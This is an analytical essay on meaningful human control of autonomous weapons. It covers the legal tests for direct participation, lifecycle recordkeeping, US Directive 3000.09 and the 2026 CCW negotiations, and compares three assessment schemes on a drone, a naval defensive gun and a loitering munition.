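The steps don't depend on time, distance or necessity. Someone who lays a mine takes a direct part even if it explodes weeks later. According to the guidance, making weapons is indirect even if it is indispensable to an attack, while one of several lookouts at an ambush takes a direct part even if the others could have managed alone. This is almost the reverse of Chockler and Halpern's measure, which gives the indispensable arms maker a 1 and the spare lookout less.

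By this test, the engineer who chose the photographs is too far from the strike to count. The ICRC made the test to limit whom soldiers may shoot, and it had good reason to make it strict, since a looser test could make every worker in an arms factory a target on the way home. The test doesn't show whether the engineer had control over the drone, because it protects people regardless of how much influence their work has.

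The guidance makes an exception for acts that don't cause harm in one step but are an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does. In a drone attack, this covers those who collect data on the target as well as the person who fires. It could also cover some programmers. Bo points out that the programmers of autonomous weapons may have to update the system or change its target parameters before or during an operation. An engineer who adjusts the lorry detector for tonight's attack on one convoy might well take a direct part in hostilities, while a colleague who made the same adjustment for general use two years ago did not. The code could be identical, but only the first engineer's work is connected to a particular attack. The case against counting design was that design work lacks this connection.

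### Keeping a record of design decisions

All of these tests need evidence about what people chose and what they knew, and the strike itself may provide very little. *A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle* (2024), from the professional engineering and standards body IEEE, divides the life of a military AI system into stages. It aims to identify the technical considerations that legal compliance requires at each stage, and to help determine who is responsible and accountable.

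The AutoPractices guide uses the same model and lists its nine stages:

1. The period before development begins
2. Research and development
3. Buying the system
4. Testing it and checking that it meets its requirements
5. Training people and fitting the system to them
6. Weighing the politics and strategy of using it
7. Command at the operational level
8. Tactical use
9. Reviewing the system, and reusing or retiring it

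These stages don't always occur in this order. After a mistaken strike, for example, a weapon may go back from review to development. Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026) adds that people mean different things by "lifecycle". Engineers mean a structured sequence of developing a system and bringing it into operation, and what it takes to govern the whole life cycle depends partly on which meaning people use. A contract that requires human control "throughout the life cycle" could therefore leave out tactical use without anyone noticing.

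The framework identifies the decisions, but armed forces still have to fill in the details. For the lorry drone, a useful record at the research stage would give the number of civilian photographs, who accepted that number, and why. At the testing stage, it would give separate error rates for civilian and military lorries. The commander's entry would confirm that the commander had received those rates and list the limits that followed from them. After a strike, the investigator would add what the drone had recommended and send the result back to the developers.

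The AutoPractices Project recommends constant feedback of this kind and setting boundaries on a system's use early. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (2025), by Ingvild Bode and three colleagues, likewise calls for building in human agency from before development until the review after use, and identifies twelve concerns across those stages. The UK MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* gives "risk owners" the job of judging throughout the life cycle whether there is enough evidence to rely on a system. Naming such a person makes the problem of many hands easier to manage, provided that person has the authority to reject the software.

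Requiring developers to record whatever they know can also discourage them from measuring risks. If a war crime requires at least knowledge of a risk, an engineer who measures and records the error rate for civilian lorries is in more legal danger than one who never measures it. The rule should instead specify what developers must measure, so that a missing measurement counts against the weapon when someone decides whether to approve it.

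## Judging whether a weapon meets a human-control requirement

Officials need a rule for approving or rejecting a weapon. The laws of war bind every state, but no treaty sets a standard of human control for autonomous weapons. A Reuters report that ThePrint carried in March 2026 described specific binding standards for such weapons as "virtually non-existent". The two most detailed official texts are an American directive that binds only one government department and a non-binding UN expert report.

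### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Designers must make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive is internal policy, so the secretary of defense can rewrite it, although the department must notify Congress's defense committees of any change within 30 days.

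The "judgment" required of people is broad and covers how, when, where and why to use a weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Someone has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate alone. American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). An American white paper from 2018 said that the "appropriate" level of judgment could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon.

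American officials preferred "judgment" to "control" because, they told the UN expert group, an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgment, if any, when "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve its recommendations (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh). The experiments on people who defer to machines support this. The argument shows that control isn't enough, but not that it is unnecessary. A commander who thinks hard before launching a weapon that nobody can stop has exercised judgment without keeping control, and the directive permits that.

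The directive demands more than a careful decision to launch. Testers have to show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it has to break off the attack or get further input from the operator. Firlej and Taeihagh see getting this input as a return to direct control. A weapon with no link to its operator can't get that input, so it has to break off.

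This comes close to the tracking condition, because the weapon has to respond to the intentions of both the operator and the commander. But the clause about intentions has no rule for when the two want different things. It also sets no maximum time between a human decision and a strike, so it mainly requires closeness in intention rather than in time.

The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding, in addition to the ordinary weapon review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these senior approvals when there is an urgent military need. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from them if they target only objects. Operators need training and a display they can readily understand, and a weapon must be tested again if its software changes. The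 directive does not cover mines, although the time between a human decision and an explosion can be longer for a mine than for almost any other weapon.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the reviews should ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. The update was due by 3 September, but no new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the one to judge weapons by.

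If the phrase "chain of command" means that a weapon should follow the more senior of two conflicting orders, it resembles the rule that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketched for cars. It also brings the same danger, because a commander's order to strike could block an operator's attempt to abort unless the new version protects the abort.

Companies can also set requirements by contract, but these look fragile. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March 2026. In January, the defense secretary had ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

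### The UN expert group's text

The expert group decides by consensus and works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its task from 2024 to 2026 was to formulate elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

For much of that time, its draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term with the campaigners' term. The phrase appears in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the draft of 18 December. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, reports that the chair moved it from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. There, it's easier to read as an extra requirement that a weapon could fail even if it complied with every older rule.

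The drafts included limits on duration, area and scale like those the ICRC wants, and they also limited targets. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), versions from May and December 2025 confined autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. These remain lawful targets while a weapon searches for them, unlike the ICRC's example of a civilian bus that has briefly carried soldiers.

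The July 2026 draft no longer contained that limit. The ICRC also wanted a ban on weapons that target people, but the draft did not include one. It did require human judgement and control during use, with several specific measures for exercising them. It prohibited using a weapon whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. Other paragraphs covered the weapon's whole life cycle, including tests in realistic and varied surroundings. The ICRC considered the draft sufficient as a basis for negotiating a treaty, but not as the treaty itself.

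The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, the day after a revised draft circulated. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report at a preparatory meeting for the November conference. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of that meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said that the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, specifies how people exercise them, and lists ways to reduce risk at various stages of the life cycle. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been lost.

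The word order may be one of those changes. In den Bosch referred to "control and human judgment", as did Türkiye in a statement on the final report. "Human" plainly applied to both nouns in the earlier phrase, but a lawyer could argue that in the new one it applies only to judgement and that software may exercise the control.

States also disagree about how close the control has to be. Human Rights Watch (2025) records that the chair asked them whether direct control was necessary. In a separate United Nations transcript, Türkiye answered that the final wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control in every phase of use. Russia called human control important but wanted to leave its forms and methods to each state. Under Russia's approach, a state could hardly fail the requirement, because it would decide how to meet it.

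The final report requires people to have whatever control they need to comply with the law, but it doesn't specify how close they must be to the outcome in time or space. The requirement also applies only to weapons that meet the group's definition, which excludes any weapon that needs an operator's intervention. It therefore doesn't cover a weapon whose operator approves every recommendation by reflex, as in the American example.

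The group had listed the stages at which people affect a weapon in its 2018 report, which called them "touchpoints":

- political direction before development
- research and development
- testing, evaluation and certification
- deployment, training, command and control
- use and abort
- assessment after use

The list helps identify the people responsible, but it doesn't specify how much control is enough at any stage, or whether plenty of control at one stage can make up for none at another. For example, a loitering munition may have had careful people at every touchpoint even though nobody can recall it after launch.

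### What the Review Conference decided

The parties to the convention met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Løvold (2026) describes how their decision weakened over the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At first, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the text included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". Friday's version proposed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand.

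At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and by half past three both were gone. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write the text, according to the legal news service Jurist. States will decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting is finished. The United States had argued for voluntary norms, and Russia had argued that existing law was enough. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". Løvold concluded that states that want real rules will have to pursue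 them elsewhere.

The convention is therefore unlikely to produce a binding standard of human control before 2029, and any one party can block it even then. Until such a standard exists, anyone judging a weapon has to use a scheme from academics.

### Three assessment schemes

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, sorts weapons by what a person still has to do in an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a slightly modified version of Sharkey's five levels:

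1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses between them.
3. A program selects a target and a person has to approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets according to goals that people set when they planned the mission or activated the weapon.

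Sharkey accepts level 1, and level 2 if people deliberate about the targets, but rejects the other three. He rejects level 3 because people tend to accept a single recommendation. His scheme is stricter than the usual labels, under which levels 1 to 3 all have a human in the loop. But a level 2 system can work like a level 3 system in practice. If a screen lists five targets and marks one as 96% certain and the others as 1% each, the operator formally has a choice but will nearly always approve the 96% target.

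Amoroso and Tamburrini start with what human control is for. They identify three roles that people must always keep:

- **Fail-safe actor.** Someone has to prevent a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm to them.
- **Accountability attractor.** If the weapon breaks international law, the conditions for holding a person criminally responsible have to be in place.
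- **Moral agency enactor.** Decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property have to come from a moral agent, which a machine is not.

If-then rules connect these roles to particular weapons. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. The "then" part gives the lowest acceptable level of control on Sharkey's list. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects such as missiles, and its surroundings are orderly enough, then level 4 is acceptable. Level 3 may be enough for targets that people chose during planning, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It may also be enough for attacks on people in deserts or on the high seas with no civilians present. Loitering, learning and swarming make a weapon harder to predict, so they count in favour of levels 1 and 2.

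Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and only an international agreement can create an exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini defend this as prudent because so little is known about how such weapons behave in a chaotic battle. This default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less control, which seems right for new weapons that attack people but works less well for defensive weapons that navies have used for decades. If states made these agreements by consensus, as they do under the convention, one state could block an exception that nearly everyone considers harmless.

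Jonathan Kwik's framework, in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), combines elements of many earlier proposals. Control begins with awareness of both the weapon and the situation around the target. Awareness informs decisions about weaponeering (the military term for choosing and setting up a weapon to suit a target) and context control (restrictions on the circumstances in which the weapon operates). Awareness and context control together allow people to predict what the weapon will do, and these elements in turn support accountability.

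Under the framework, awareness can fail because people don't understand the weapon, trust it too much, or know too little about the surroundings. Of the three schemes, only this one requires an assessor to look directly at what people know, so two crews with identical weapons on the same level could get different verdicts.

Kwik explicitly requires the commander, not just the operator, to understand the weapon, so Calvert's complaint that Kwik includes only the operator is slightly unfair. But Calvert is right that Kwik leaves out designers. In the example of the drone that mistakes civilian lorries for military ones, an assessor who followed Kwik would discover that the commander didn't know the error rate, but would get less help in finding the developers who never measured it.

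### Three weapons under the three schemes

A remotely piloted drone, a ship's defensive gun and a loitering munition show how widely the schemes' results can differ. The drone's crew find a target on their screens and fire a missile at it. In automatic mode, the gun detects incoming missiles and shoots at them while a sailor watches, ready to switch it off. The loitering munition circles over an area for hours, searching for enemy radars, and no one can communicate with it after launch.

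Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss real versions of the last two, the American Phalanx gun and Israel's Harpy NG, which can spend up to nine hours searching for targets. The other verdicts in the table are inferences from each scheme's rules.

| Weapon | Sharkey's levels | Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules | Kwik's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Level 1, acceptable | Acceptable | Depends on what the crew know |
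| Ship's gun in automatic mode | Level 4, unacceptable | Acceptable if states agree on an exception | Probably acceptable at sea, with a trained crew |
| Loitering munition with no link | Level 5, unacceptable | Unacceptable, unless the limits are extremely tight | Could be acceptable on a well-chosen mission |

The verdict on the drone is the least secure, though the case seems easy, because it could change even if the aircraft and its missiles stayed the same. Suppose the drone's software starts to recommend targets one at a time, so that the crew only approve or reject them. The drone would then drop to level 3 on Sharkey's scheme and fail. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it against a building that planners had already chosen, but not against a vehicle that turns up unexpectedly in a town.

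A level 1 drone can also be under poor control. The crew of the USS Vincennes chose their own target in 1988 and mistook an airliner for a fighter. On Sharkey's list, that attack would count as level 1, the best level. Under Kwik's framework, it would rate lower for awareness, because the captain had false information about the aircraft he was shooting at.

Applying Sharkey's levels to the gun may give a harsher verdict than Sharkey would, because Sharkey has discussed weapons that only intercept missiles and shells as a separate class. The gun defends a ship against objects, so letting it choose targets is safer than with most weapons. But it's doubtful that it belongs on level 4. If a missile flies at 300 metres a second and the gun can hit it from 1.5 kilometres away, the engagement lasts five seconds. A sailor could hardly recognise a mistake and stop the gun in that time. The useful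 human decision was the captain's order to switch to automatic mode, so in practice the gun is a level 5 weapon.

That brings the gun much closer to the loitering munition than it appears in the table. People make the last useful decision about both before any target appears. The gun is safer because it fires at a narrow range of objects, close to a ship whose crew can see what else is nearby and can switch it off as soon as a friendly aircraft approaches. Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules cover most of these differences, while Sharkey's levels cover none of them because they include neither the target nor the place.

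The gun would not yet meet the rules, however, because they require an international agreement before any weapon can operate below level 2, and states have not made one. On a strict reading, every navy that uses such a gun today breaks the rules, although Amoroso and Tamburrini clearly want to allow it and criticise stricter proposals for banning weapons that nobody had objected to.

The loitering munition produces the widest disagreement. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that it fails in all three human roles. Nobody can stop it if it malfunctions. If the enemy moves a radar next to a hospital during the nine hours, the commander can plausibly call this unforeseeable, which may prevent a conviction. The commander also chose an area to search rather than a particular target. The munition can meet the requirement only if its mission is so tightly restricted in space and time that the choice of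 target is reliably traceable to a person. They reason similarly about missiles fired together at one specific line of enemy tanks, which they count as level 1 even though the missiles divide the tanks among themselves.

To pass under Kwik's framework, a commander would need to understand the munition's sensor, choose the munition because the target is a radar, send it over empty sea, and set a time limit short enough for the forecast to remain reliable. Sending the same munition over a city for nine hours would fail, because nobody could predict what would be near the radar when the munition struck. The framework assesses individual missions, so an official who had to approve the munition in general could only approve it with conditions.

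The schemes reach different verdicts because they measure closeness at different points. Sharkey's levels depend on how close a person is to the choice of target. Amoroso and Tamburrini start with the same measure but adjust the result according to the danger. Kwik's framework depends on how well what people know before the attack matches what happens during it. A state that wanted to keep its loitering munitions would prefer Kwik's scheme, while a campaigner who wanted to ban them would prefer Sharkey's.

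The American directive gives results closer to Kwik's. The drone must meet the general standard of judgment, but it generally doesn't need senior approval because it is semi-autonomous. The gun is exempt from senior approval because it is a supervised defence. The loitering munition can go into service once it passes both senior reviews. The UN report applies to the loitering munition but not to the drone. It may also apply to the gun, depending on how one reads "without intervention by an operator".

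### What an inspector would need

An inspector first has to decide which systems count as part of the weapon. CSIS argues for treating a whole kill chain, the sequence of systems that finds a target and strikes it, as a weapon system. On that view, the drone's inspector would also have to examine the software that recommends targets, even if it runs in a distant office.

Compliance is also hard to judge because the level of control is often a software setting. The same drone may wait for approval on one mission and fire without it on the next, with no visible difference. Inspectors could compare the software in the field with the approved version, but this would not show which mode a crew had selected. For that, they need mission records that include the mode, the recommendation, what the screen displayed, and when the operator responded. A loitering munition destroys itself in the attack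 and has no link for sending records back, so its settings at launch may be the only evidence left.

Response times alone can't distinguish judgement from reflex, because an expert may recognise a target in two seconds. A better test is to mix wrong recommendations into an exercise without warning the operator. Suppose an operator approves 30% of wrong recommendations. The chance that this operator rejects all of five wrong recommendations is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so a short test could miss the problem. With 20 wrong recommendations, the chance is less than 0.1%. The exercise also has to include correct recommendations, because otherwise an operator who rejected everything would pass.

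Showing that a weapon is reliable takes many trials. If it attacks the wrong object in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 1%, an inspector needs 299 tests without a mistake, because a weapon with a *p* of 1% would have just under a 5% chance of passing them all. Showing with the same confidence that *p* is below 0.1% takes 2,995 tests. Developers can run that many in simulation but could hardly do so with real munitions. The result also holds only for conditions like those in the tests, so 2,995 perfect runs over a desert would be little evidence of how the weapon would perform over a port.

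To apply Kwik's framework, the inspector would need evidence about the people using the weapon. The inspector could ask commanders to write down before each exercise what they expect the weapon to attack and what they think could go wrong, then compare their forecasts with the results. A commander who is regularly surprised lacks the awareness the framework requires, even if the training records are good. To apply Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules, the inspector would need the mission order, the boundaries of the search area and the evidence that civilians were absent.

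Governments can collect all this about their own weapons. In the United States, the department's testers and senior reviewers have access to the systems, and Congress is due to receive yearly reports until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys. Foreign inspectors would have more difficulty getting this information, because the convention has no inspectorate and a state would be reluctant to show its targeting software to a rival, who could use it to hide from the weapons.

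States could compare their procedures without revealing any software. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists four workshops that UNIDIR planned to hold during the expert group's final session. Delegates would work through realistic scenarios and answer legal questions about each. If governments published their answers to the same scenarios, others could see how their standards differed, for example whether each would launch a loitering munition over a busy harbour. The answers would not show whether states followed those standards in war.

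No government, court or UN body appears to use a proximity scale to decide whether a weapon complies. The American clause on commander and operator intentions comes closest, but it covers only two holders of reasons and does not put them in order. An inspector could apply the scale by testing one reason at a time. In a simulation, the weapon would face the same scene twice, once under a rule of engagement that permits the strike and once under one that forbids it. It would then face the scene twice more, with and without an operator's command to abort. If the weapon behaved the same way in both runs of a pair, it would not be responding to the reason being tested. The inspector could run these tests with existing simulators, but there is no official standard for how many a weapon has to pass.
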